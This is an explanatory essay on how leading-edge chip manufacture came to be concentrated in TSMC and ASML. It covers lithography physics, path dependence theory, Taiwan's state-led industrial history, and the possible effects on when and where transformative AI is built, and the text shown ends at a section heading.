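# The concentration of advanced chipmaking: how it came about and how far it could change when and where transformative AI is built

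## How an AI chip is made, and what it means for the outcome to be contingent

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced accelerators, and it prints their finest layers with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. TSMC and ASML were both founded in the 1980s.

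How the industry came to depend on these two firms, and whether it could have developed differently, are historical questions that still matter today. China claims Taiwan, and a war there could cut off the hardware that AI developers rely on. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. If that change happens, when and where it does may depend partly on who can make chips, and where.

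### From design to data center

An AI chip begins at a fabless company, which designs chips and has others make them. Nvidia and AMD sell their chips, while Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. Design alone is expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU architectures and designs.

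A chip's designers send a layout for each of its layers to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry's factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds transistors and wiring on it layer by layer, repeating a cycle of coating, printing, etching, cleaning and measuring. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 500 stages over four to six months and finds that no company or country can perform every role itself. Foundries sell each generation of the process under a node name, such as 7 nm or N3, though the number no longer measures any one feature. The leading edge is the newest one or two nodes in volume production.

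Nvidia's B200 is a good example of a finished AI chip. Its processor consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 800 mm² each. That is close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so a designer who wants a bigger processor has to join two dies. Nvidia says its newer Rubin GPU also has two dies at the size limit in one package, with 336 billion transistors in total.

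High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor, in stacks of chips made by memory manufacturers (SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron). The B200 carries 192 GB of it, against 80 GB on the older H100, because the arithmetic units stand idle when data arrive too slowly. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory on a common base, using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, an estimate from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts packaging at $1,100 and the two logic dies at only $900. Failed packages add roughly another $1,000, with a range of $420 to $1,700, because the dies and memory in them are lost too. The B200's reported selling price is $30,000 to $40,000.

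Epoch AI also estimates that the foundry makes the logic about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Server makers then build the accelerators into racks, and a cloud company usually buys the racks and wires them together by the thousand. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power.

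### Printing finer than the light allows

Of those several hundred stages, lithography determines how small the features can be. A lithography machine is essentially a projector, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Light shines through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

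Light blurs at this scale, and the limit follows a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. For a tight row of lines, it is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, and diffraction prevents it from falling below 0.25. A row of lines splits the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer, and the optics must catch at least two neighboring beams to reproduce the row. For the finest row they can reproduce, the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, and the half-pitch is a quarter of λ/NA. Engineers get close to this limit by adjusting the illumination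 and by distorting the mask in advance so that the blurred image comes out right.

Two kinds of lithography machine matter for advanced chips. Immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) above 1, the limit in air. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a far shorter wavelength.

| | Immersion (DUV) | EUV |
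|---|---|---|
| Wavelength λ | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture NA | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Practical k1 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Half-pitch | about 40 nm | about 13 nm |
| Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | about 36 nm | about 10 nm |

The wavelength shrinks fourteenfold, but the features shrink only threefold because the mirrors in this example have about a quarter of the numerical aperture of the immersion lens. The EUV machine has to use mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light.

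The formula limits a single exposure, but a fab can print finer features by exposing the same layer more than once. In the simplest form of multiple patterning, engineers divide a dense row of lines between two masks. The fab prints and etches one set with a line every 80 nm, then prints the other set in the gaps. The finished layer has a line every 40 nm, a half-pitch of 20 nm, but the second set has to land within a few nanometers of its proper place. Another method avoids this alignment problem by printing only one set of lines. The fab coats the sides of the lines with a thin film, then removes the lines and keeps the film, which leaves two lines for every one printed. Repeating the process brings the half-pitch to 10 nm, finer than the 13 nm of one EUV exposure, but it only produces regular rows, which further exposures must then cut to shape.

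An older machine can therefore print the features of a newer one, but each doubling adds rounds of coating, etching and measuring, which tie up equipment and create more chances for defects. This lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, especially for big chips. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the chip. If D is 0.1, a 1 cm² phone chip yields 90% and an 8 cm² accelerator die yields 45%. If extra patterning doubles the defects, those yields fall to 82% and 20%. Designers recover part of the loss by selling dies with the faulty blocks switched off, but a manufacturer that can make decent phone chips on older machines may still struggle with AI accelerators.

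### Why compute matters, and how much of it is new

AI developers have improved their models in large part by using more computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls the growth of compute, both in the largest training runs and in research generally, "a crucial ingredient" of better capabilities. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although data on closed models are sparse after early 2025. The other main ingredient is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve more with the same compute. The two are hard to separate because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require chips.

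Any estimate of a chip shortage's effects has to distinguish the stock of compute already in place from the flow that the industry adds each year. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of them were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, or 12 million if it lags by two. The stock had tripled within the year, so roughly two thirds of it, some 13 million H100-equivalents, was less than a year old.

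Because the stock is so young, its growth depends almost entirely on new production. If production had stayed at its 2025 level, the stock would have grown from 20 million to 33 million and then to 47 million. That is growth of 67% in the first year and 40% in the second, down from 200% the year before. If production had stopped altogether, developers could still have trained models and done research with the existing 20 million. The effects of lost production are also delayed. When a fab fails to make a logic die, there is one fewer accelerator about four months later, and the data center that would have used it is affected later still.

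### Contingency and path dependence

Scholars use "contingent" to mean several things, including chance, unpredictability and free choice, as the quotations in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* show. In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. This makes contingency a matter of degree and separates it from chance, because an event can have definite causes and still be contingent if slightly different beginnings would have led elsewhere. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, uses convergence as the test, so an outcome was close to inevitable if all or most of the paths that were once possible lead to it. Calling the concentration of chipmaking contingent therefore means that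 it depended on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged its keys around 1870 to keep the typebars of an early machine from jamming, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. David gave three reasons for this. Keyboards and typists' habits had to match, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more worth buying, and retraining was costly. Chipmaking has close counterparts to all three. Designers fit their layouts to one foundry's process, high volume helps pay for the next fab and lets engineers learn how to raise yield, and a finished fab has hardly any other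 use.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) opens with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. One side gets ahead by accident, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and soon everyone drives on that side. The "small events" of the title are those too fine for an observer's model to capture.

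*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) gives a later version with numbers, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert sets out in *Path Dependence*. Buyers who prefer technology A and buyers who prefer technology B arrive in random order. Each gets a payoff of 10 from their favorite and 8 from the other, and every ten earlier adopters of a technology raise its payoff by 1, so a lead of 20 adopters offsets a buyer's preference. While neither technology leads by more than 20, everyone chooses their favorite and the lead changes at random, as in a game of coin tossing. Once A is more than 20 ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never recovers. One technology is certain to get that far ahead eventually, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

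In this model, concentration is certain, and only the winner is contingent on small events. A similar result holds for where an industry settles, if firms gain without limit from being near one another. *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (Arthur, 1989) proves that the whole industry then ends up in one region, and that both the region's attractions and the order in which firms arrive decide which. If the gains level off, some orders of arrival still produce a single center, but others leave several regions sharing the industry. Whether chipmaking had to gather in one place therefore depends on how far its advantages of size and proximity keep growing.

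Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to much of this. The ergonomic studies they cited gave the rival Dvorak keyboard an advantage of two to six percent at most, and they doubted that markets stay stuck with an inferior technology when people can foresee a better one. Puffert illustrates the point with another of Arthur's tables, in which the better technology gives its first adopter a payoff of only 4, against 10 for its rival, but improves three times as fast. Buyers who consider only their own payoff never choose it. A supplier who believed in it could sell it below cost, compensating the first buyer for the six-point gap and the twentieth for almost nothing, after which buyers would choose it without a discount. A government that subsidizes a new fab is making much the same bet. Puffert replies that foresight tends to be poor in the early days of a technology, when it would matter.

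The dispute over efficiency is mostly irrelevant to the history of chips. TSMC may well be the best foundry in the world, but we can still ask whether another firm with the same early orders would have become the best instead. Part of the objection does hold, because chipmakers, their customers and several governments looked ahead and spent heavily to steer the outcome. An accident in this history therefore counts as decisive only if nobody had both the motive and the means to undo it.

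### Three questions, and what makes a supplier indispensable

On Arthur's island, everyone was almost certain to end up driving on the same side of the road, but it could have been either side, and the choice made little difference to how fast anyone got home. The same three questions apply to chipmaking: whether leading-edge manufacture had to become concentrated at all, whether it had to be concentrated in TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, and how much either fact changes the course of AI. Answering one does not settle the others. Rising costs might have left room for only one leading foundry under almost any history, without determining which country it would be in. And TSMC's rise could turn out to be highly contingent yet matter little for AI, if a rival would have delivered equally good chips a year or two later.

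The effect of a future disruption depends mainly on whether it hits a single point, meaning a supplier or place whose loss would stop the whole chain because no substitute could be ready in time. Market share alone can mislead, because a firm with 30% of a market may be a single point if its rivals are already at full capacity and need years to expand, while even a firm with 90% is not one if rivals can replace its output before customers use up their inventories.

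The two measures differ widely for advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, and that TSMC had around 90% of that production. On shares alone, the 10% outside TSMC would nearly cover what AI needs if AI firms outbid everyone else for it. But a layout for TSMC's process does not work in a Samsung or Intel fab. The designers would have to adapt it and order new masks, and the new foundry would have to raise its yield on a very large die, before the months of ordinary production could begin.

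## How Taiwan came to have a contract chipmaker, 1974–2008

Taiwan's chip industry began as a government project. In 1973 the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three state laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) to bring in foreign technology and pass it on to local companies. The oil crisis followed within months and growth fell from 10% a year to 1 or 2%, the engineer Chintay Shih recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), and Sun wanted industries that did not rely on cheap labor. In 1974, after talks with Pan Wen-yuan, an expatriate who led a research team at the American electronics company RCA, Sun decided to spend US$10 million over four years on integrated circuits, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. Shih estimated that a year of the project cost about as much as a kilometer of highway.

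### Learning from RCA

Taiwan had no chipmaker of its own, so the plan was to license a process from an American company and have that company train Taiwanese engineers. DIGITIMES reports that the government approached 14 firms, while Shih remembers 28 requests for proposals. Many firms ignored the training requirement or turned the project down. RCA accepted the project for a license fee of $3.5 million. Its chip business was already in decline, which probably made it more willing to share what it knew. ITRI signed the contract on March 5, 1976, a date Taiwan Today confirms, and sent the first 19 engineers to the United States in April.

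RCA was strong in CMOS, a way of pairing transistors so that a circuit draws little power when idle. Most of the industry then preferred NMOS, which was faster and took up less silicon. Robert Tsao, a manager on the project, said in his own interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that ITRI picked RCA for its CMOS, which suited consumer electronics. Shih remembers ITRI pressing for NMOS as well as CMOS until RCA dropped NMOS halfway through the contract, which would partly explain why Taiwan's engineers trained on CMOS. CMOS later became the standard for nearly all chips.

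The project also nearly broke its contract with RCA. RCA would guarantee yields only if ITRI bought the same equipment RCA used, but Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases, and the audit office at first refused to make an exception. Tsao got around the rule by buying through a state agency's New York office. He calls the method illegal, and investigators pursued him for almost a year. A stricter official could have delayed the project but probably would not have ended it, because Sun had staked so much on it.

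The yield at ITRI's pilot plant passed 70%, better than at RCA's own factories, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s and the 1980s* (2024). Tsao credits new equipment and a low initial target, and Shih adds careful operators and engineers who were overqualified for factory work. But the process itself was behind the leading edge. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, estimated that it was one generation behind when Taiwan licensed it from RCA, and that by 1987, after more than a decade of state research, ITRI had slipped to two and a half generations behind. Taiwan had, however, gained a few hundred people who knew how to run a fab.

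In 1980 ITRI spun off part of the team as United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's first chip company. Shih says many private investors capped their stakes at 15% and some dropped out, so the government pressed companies and banks to provide the money, which was $12.5 million according to Business Next. UMC made chips for telephones, watches and toys, and sold them under its own name. In 1983 Taiwan's telephone exports rose from 4 million to 24 million, and UMC, which made the dialer chips, earned large profits. Then orders collapsed, and by Tsao's account the factory had almost nothing to make for nearly half a year.

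### Morris Chang and the founding of TSMC

Chang left China for the United States at 18 and joined Texas Instruments (TI) in 1958. Within months he raised the yield of a transistor line from practically zero to 25–30%, and he later ran the company's entire semiconductor business for six years. TI then gave him its struggling consumer division, which did not recover, and after that a staff job. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview*, from 2007, he said he felt he "had been put out to the pasture." The only post left above him was chief executive, and he had given up hope of getting it. He resigned in 1983 without a job offer. Several companies called after newspapers reported the news, and he became president of one, General Instrument in New York. He found that it mostly bought and sold other businesses, and he resigned after little more than a year, again with no job lined up. Taiwan then offered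 him the presidency of ITRI, which he took up in 1985.

A few weeks later K. T. Li, a minister without portfolio who had promoted Taiwan's technology industries for years, asked Chang to plan a new semiconductor company in four days. Chang worked largely by elimination. Taiwan was weak in research, chip design, marketing and patents, and a company that sold its own chips would have to beat Intel, TI and the Japanese. Taiwan's one potential strength was manufacturing. A foundry needed no designs of its own and could use a simpler sales force, and most patent disputes at the time concerned circuits rather than manufacturing processes. Chang called it the "least evil choice." The obvious flaw was that there were almost no fabless companies to serve.

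Chang told TVBS News that Premier Yu Kuo-hwa insisted on a foreign partner with semiconductor expertise, so Chang approached Intel and TI. They and other companies declined, leaving Philips as "the only willing significant investor." The state's development fund took about 48% of the shares, Philips 27.5%, and Taiwanese private investors the rest. Philips had co-founded ASML three years earlier, and it already had factories in Taiwan and a good relationship with Li. Shih, who joined Chang in the negotiations, thinks Philips had long been comfortable investing abroad because its home market was small.

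Accounts differ on what Philips contributed besides money. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance* says Philips transferred its existing technology for very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the period's term for dense chips, while ITRI supplied the workforce. Shih says ITRI had developed the six-inch wafer process itself, and he puts more weight on patents, because access to Philips's intellectual property would help protect TSMC from infringement claims. TSMC also hoped to sell Philips part of its output and had to adapt its process accordingly. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company that far behind could use better processes as well as legal protection.

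The state's help to TSMC went well beyond buying shares. ITRI had spent five years and, by Tsao's figures, $100 million on a second pilot plant, which TSMC rented, with 500 to 600 trained staff, for $2 million. Tsao ran UMC, TSMC's rival, and had reason to resent the deal, so his figures may be biased, but Shih confirms that TSMC took over the plant. UMC had received no plant on such terms and even had to compete with ITRI's first one for orders.

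The founding of TSMC in 1987 therefore depended on several events that could easily have gone differently. TI might have made Chang chief executive, or General Instrument might have suited him. If Philips had refused too, the premier's condition would not have been met. Chang told TVBS News that as head of TI he would have taken the stake that Philips took, but with Chang in Dallas, it isn't clear that anyone in Taiwan would have offered TI such a deal.

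### Why a factory without products could find customers

Tsao compared a fab to a hotel, which breaks even when it is 60% full and after that keeps about 80 cents of every extra dollar as profit. On those figures, a fab running at 90% of capacity makes a profit equal to 24% of its maximum revenue, and one running at 40% makes a loss equal to 16% of it. A company that makes only its own products can fill its fab only when those products sell, as UMC learned from the telephone slump. A foundry can combine orders for telephones, computers and toys, which are less likely to collapse at the same time.

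Customers wanted a contract chipmaker for a different reason. As the Chip History Center's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry* points out, other chipmakers offered foundry services only as a side business to fill spare capacity, and they competed with the companies they served. A small design firm therefore had to show its plans to a potential rival, and it could lose its supply in a boom, when the chipmaker wanted the capacity back. TSMC had no products of its own to favor or protect, so its promise not to compete with its customers was believable even while its technology lagged.

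Contract chipmaking could work only if designers could do their job without understanding the factory. In the 1970s they largely had to understand it, and each new process meant redoing the design work. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of the research laboratory Xerox PARC addressed this in *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, published around 1980. They wrote the rules for a layout as multiples of a single length, λ (unrelated to the wavelength in the Rayleigh criterion). A transistor gate had to be at least 2λ wide, for example, and a metal wire 3λ. If a fab improved its process so that λ fell from 2 micrometers to 1, the same drawing could shrink by half and still follow the rules. Real processes do not shrink quite so neatly, but a designer could now work from a short list of rules without knowing how the fab met them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the approach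 with a service that collected university designs and sent them to a fab together.

These ideas reached Taiwan before Chang did. Mead visited around 1980, with Shih as his guide, and ITRI then set up a Common Design Center with shared rules, software and libraries of standard circuits. Professors and students designed chips, and ITRI's plant made them. This was a small foundry service, though it did not have to support itself as a business.

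TSMC's first years were hard. A few fabless companies already existed in the United States, including Xilinx, founded in 1984, but they bought their wafers mainly from Japanese chipmakers, whose technology they trusted more. TSMC relied largely on what Chang called leftovers, orders that big manufacturers placed when their own fabs were full and withdrew when demand fell. It lost money in 1987 and 1990.

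From about 1991 the fabless firms multiplied. Chang had seen designers at TI and General Instrument who wanted to start companies but could not raise the money for a fab, and he had hoped that a foundry would let them start without one. He estimates that there were fewer than 100 fabless companies before 1991 and close to 1,000 by 2007. By then their annual revenue was $50 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007). Each new design firm gave TSMC more volume, and a stronger TSMC made it easier to start the next design firm. Arthur's model has the same kind of feedback, but Chang was deliberately betting on it.

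### Whether it took Chang, and whether it took Taiwan

Even without Chang, someone would probably have built a dedicated foundry. Tsao says that he proposed one in 1984, as a new company that would manufacture for others while UMC concentrated on design. Li told him to consult Chang, who was then still at General Instrument, and Tsao and Chang had dinner in the United States. According to Tsao, Chang then wrote to Li that the plan was unworkable and that only memory chips had a future in Taiwan. Chang disputes Tsao's claim to the idea. Shih declines to name an inventor, and he understood Tsao's plan to mean that UMC would share its capacity while keeping its own products.

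Whoever is right, Taiwan had a reason to build a shared fab before TSMC existed. Between about 1984 and 1986, engineers returning from overseas founded Vitelic, Quasel and Mosel, and asked the government to pay for their factories. The government could not afford one for each company, so a single fab serving all of them was a fairly natural answer. Shih recalls that officials were already working on the problem when Chang arrived. Mead and Conway's methods, and the fabless firms buying from Japan, also predate TSMC. Together, this is good evidence that the business model did not depend on one man.

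The later foundries are weaker evidence. UMC began to switch only in 1995, and Tsao considered Chartered, a state-backed company in Singapore, still immature when UMC entered. By then TSMC had shown that the business could make money. Companies that copied a proven model might not have taken the same risk in 1987, when nearly every company Chang approached had said no. Without TSMC, fabless firms might have relied on spare capacity in Japan for several more years, with less security and slower growth, until a government or a group of customers financed a dedicated supplier.

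The evidence for the contract model also does little to explain why it arose in Taiwan. Mead and Conway worked in California, many of the early customers were American, and Japan had better fabs. The previous decade's preparation favored Taiwan, which had the engineers, the second pilot plant and a state willing to own half of a company with no obvious market. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* attributes much of this to a small group of officials, most of them trained as engineers, whom one-party rule shielded from political pressure. Li modeled the Hsinchu Science Park on Silicon Valley, and it opened in 1980 next to ITRI and two technical universities. American executives, including Pat Haggerty, Chang's former boss at TI, advised the government.

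In 1974, whether Taiwan would get a foundry depended heavily on Sun, Pan and whether any American firm would agree to teach Taiwan to make chips. Singapore and South Korea also had governments that wanted a chip industry, and a foundry could have developed in either. By 1985 Taiwan had a trained workforce and a nearly finished plant, so a foundry there required less luck. It still required someone who could persuade the cabinet and a foreign investor, and Chang's record at TI made him unusually well placed to do both.

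### Copper at 130 nm

Tsao decided to turn UMC into a foundry in 1995, eight years after TSMC was founded, and formed three joint ventures with American design houses. All of these partners were already TSMC customers, and Tsao says TSMC responded by making them sign long-term contracts or lose their supply. He blames UMC's smaller market share on its late start and on customers' reluctance to leave a supplier they know. Chang cited an analyst's calculation that TSMC had earned 110% of dedicated foundries' combined profits up to about 2005, meaning that the others together had lost money.

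Even so, UMC was a serious rival in 2000, when it merged the joint ventures into the parent company and had roughly two thirds of TSMC's sales. Both companies then faced a difficult change in how they wired their chips. Thinner wires have more resistance, and wires that are closer together have more capacitance, meaning that a signal has to move more charge. Both effects slow signals down. Copper has over a third less resistance than the aluminum that chipmakers had used until then, and new insulators, called low-k, reduce the capacitance. IBM had shipped the first copper chips in 1998, and for the 130 nm node it planned to combine copper with SiLK, a Dow Chemical polymer that fabs spread over the wafer as a liquid.

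UMC joined IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon to develop the process. TSMC turned down IBM's technology and had its engineers develop its own process under its research head, Shang-Yi Chiang. They used insulators deposited from a gas, a more familiar method. TSMC gave up IBM's head start in copper, but it kept control of the schedule, and what its engineers learned stayed in its own fabs. IBM's insulator, SiLK, expanded too much when heated, which strained the connections between layers, and IBM eventually abandoned it. In the usual account, TSMC reached dependable volume production well before UMC.

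TSMC's victory was less clean than that account suggests, because it also had trouble at 130 nm. Nvidia's first graphics chip on the process came out months late, and in 2003 Nvidia took some of its next orders to IBM, which showed that customers could still switch manufacturers. But UMC never regained its position, and by 2008 its sales had fallen to less than a third of TSMC's. It later stopped competing at the newest nodes and turned to specialized chips, as AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan's First Semiconductor Company* (2025) describes.

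TSMC was already larger and more profitable than UMC, so it is hard to say how much the failure of one insulator, SiLK, affected the outcome. If SiLK had worked, UMC would have had a competitive process and IBM's research behind it. It could have kept competing for the lead for another node or two, or even overtaken TSMC. The world's leading foundry would still have had its headquarters in Hsinchu, though perhaps with more of its process research in New York.

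## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines, 1984–2019

Philips, a founding investor in TSMC, spent the early 1980s trying to get rid of the lithography project that became ASML. Two engineers at its research laboratory, Herman van Heek and Gijs Bouwhuis, had proposed the project in 1971, according to The Chip Letter's *The Founding of ASML*. Chipmakers then printed by pressing a mask against the wafer, which could ruin the mask after ten prints and leave only 10% of the chips working. Van Heek and Bouwhuis wanted to project a reduced image of one chip at a time, as lithography machines still do. They had a working machine by the end of 1973, but Philips was slow to turn it into a product. The American company GCA began selling such machines, known as steppers, in 1978 and had earned more than $100 million from them by 1981. Philips's stepper was more precise, but it used hydraulics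 to move the wafer, which risked a disastrous oil leak in the fab.

When Philips began selling off minor businesses in 1982, three possible partners looked at the stepper and lost interest. ASM International, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, wanted it, but Philips at first considered the firm too small. In March 1984 the two companies agreed on a joint venture, to which each contributed $2.1 million. ASM International paid in cash, while Philips's share included 17 steppers, most of them unfinished. The 47 employees Philips transferred won the right to return within four years. ASML's managers soon estimated that they needed $100 million to catch up with their rivals, and concluded that nobody would buy the oil-driven steppers. According to The Chip Letter's *The Founding of ASML Part 2*, the founding contract left out the electric replacement that Philips was already developing.

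ASML switched to electric motors, and in 1986 it launched a better stepper and began its partnership with Carl Zeiss, the German lens maker. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that came to lead the market, built their own lenses and most other parts. ASML could not afford to, so it bought its parts from other firms and designed the machine as a set of modules.

In 1988 ASML still had few customers. ASM International withdrew, and Philips, which was cutting costs everywhere, considered closing ASML. One member of the Philips board persuaded the others to fund ASML once more. ASML's *History* credits Henk Bodt, while Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, credits Gerd Lorenz, who worried about Europe's dependence on Asia for chips.

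TSMC also helped, though how much is unclear. ASML dates its first progress in Asia to the years after Philips co-founded TSMC. According to an often repeated story, a fire at TSMC's fab saved ASML because the insurance paid for a second set of machines. ASML mentions neither a fire nor replacement orders in its *History*, so the story is best treated as unconfirmed. Even ordinary orders from TSMC would have mattered to a company with so few customers.

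The PAS 5500, introduced in 1991, made ASML profitable. Nikon's equivalent was more precise, but engineers could repair ASML's machine quickly by replacing a module, so it stood idle less. In ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500*, a former application engineer recalls that the first one went to IBM's fab in Fishkill, New York. ASML went public in 1995, and by 2000 it was the world's second-largest lithography company.

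That year it offered to buy the fourth-largest, the lithography business of Silicon Valley Group (SVG). The US government approved the purchase in 2001 after a long security review, on condition that ASML sell SVG's Tinsley unit, which made precision optics. The deal put ASML ahead of Nikon and Canon and gave it a way to sell to Intel, a longtime SVG customer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) points out that the deal also left the United States without a lithography company of its own.

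### Water instead of a new wavelength

Chipmakers had always printed finer features mainly by moving to shorter wavelengths. Around 2000 the best machines used 193 nm light, and the industry planned to use 157 nm next. By the Rayleigh criterion, that would have made features 19% smaller. But ordinary lens glass absorbs and distorts light at 157 nm, so lens makers had to use calcium fluoride, a crystal that is expensive to polish and tends to crack when heated. The industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem.

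The alternative was to keep the 193 nm light and change what lay between the lens and the wafer. The numerical aperture in the Rayleigh criterion is

NA = n × sin θ

where θ is the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer and n is the refractive index of the material it passes through. For air n is 1, and for water, at this wavelength, it is about 1.44. A good dry lens has an NA of about 0.93. With k1 at 0.28, such a lens prints a half-pitch of 58 nm with 193 nm light and 47 nm with 157 nm light. Water raises the NA to 1.34, and the old 193 nm light then prints 40 nm. Put differently, light of 193 nm has a wavelength of only 134 nm inside water, so a layer of water achieved more than the new laser and the new lens material together.

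According to The Fab's *Lithography Wars*, Burn Lin made this case in July 2002 to more than 200 people at a workshop on 157 nm lithography. He had moved to TSMC after 22 years at IBM. ASML, which had organized the workshop with SEMATECH, the American industry's research consortium, had evidently taken 157 nm seriously too, but it changed course quickly. It released its first immersion machine in 2003, a version for volume production in 2006, and one with an NA of 1.35 in 2007. Nikon did not give up 157 nm until 2005, when ASML already had 53% of the market.

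Nikon then sold immersion machines too, so the late start can't be the whole explanation. ASML's TWINSCAN design of 2001 had two wafer tables and measured one wafer while printing another, so its expensive lens could print more wafers per hour. Hacker reports that ASML could charge $55 million for a machine when Nikon's cost $30 million. He also blames the secrecy of Nikon and Canon, which developed their technology largely alone, while ASML let chipmakers try its machines at IMEC, a Belgian research center. He may be right, but the two tables and the lost years at 157 nm are firmer explanations, because people tend to find virtues in a company's culture after it has won.

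Immersion lithography gave ASML the profits to keep developing EUV, but it also made EUV less urgent, because fabs could use immersion machines with multiple patterning for several more nodes.

### From X-rays to EUV

EUV began as a way around the problems of X-ray lithography, in which a mask sits a few micrometers above the wafer and casts a shadow on it. No lens shrinks the image, so the mask's pattern has to be as fine as the chip's. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, worked on this method around 1983. In *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Kinoshita, 2005), he recalled that the exposure machine and the light-sensitive coating were adequate, but the masks caused too much trouble. He wanted to project a reduced image from a larger mask. Lenses either absorb X-rays or let them pass straight through, and ordinary mirrors barely reflect them. But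 researchers building X-ray telescopes and microscopes had started making mirrors with many thin layers, which did reflect X-rays.

Kinoshita's group printed its first lines in 1985. When he presented them to the Japan Society of Applied Physics in 1986, the audience thought it "a big fish story." Researchers at Bell Labs, AT&T's laboratory, proposed similar work to the US government that year, and the reviewers replied that nobody would ever need 0.1-micrometer features on silicon chips. Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, got an equally bad reception when he presented his own scheme in 1988. He recalled at a 2020 conference that he went home vowing never to speak about it again (quoted in Hofman, *Making EUV*, 2022). But a week after the presentation, William Brinkman of Bell Labs called him, then persuaded the Department of Energy to pay for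 a program.

At a conference in 1989, Kinoshita showed a pattern with 0.5-micrometer features, and a Bell Labs researcher questioned him at length over dinner. A year later, Bell Labs printed 0.05-micrometer features. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. In 1993 the researchers agreed on the name "extreme ultraviolet," partly to avoid association with X-ray lithography, which was not working.

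EUV was still only one of several candidates to replace conventional lithography, and a long way from the favorite.

| Method | How it prints | Main difficulty | Prominent backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray proximity | X-rays cast the shadow of a mask just above the wafer | The mask must be as fine as the chip | IBM, NTT, Canon |
| Electron beam | Electrons draw the pattern directly or pass through a mask | Very slow, and electrons heat and distort the mask | IBM, Bell Labs, Nikon |
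| Ion projection | Charged atoms pass through a mask | Slow, with large and expensive ion sources | Bell Labs |
| EUV | Mirrors carry the image of a reflecting mask to the wafer | Near-perfect mirrors and masks, and a bright source | Intel, US national laboratories, later ASML |

*How ASML Got EUV* (Potter, 2025) reports that IBM alone spent an estimated $1 billion or more on X-ray lithography, including about $25 million for a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces X-rays. Electron beams have very fine resolution, but one beam takes tens of hours to draw a single modern wafer, and a production machine has to print roughly a hundred an hour. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-ray, electron projection and ion projection.

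### Intel takes over, and ASML gets in

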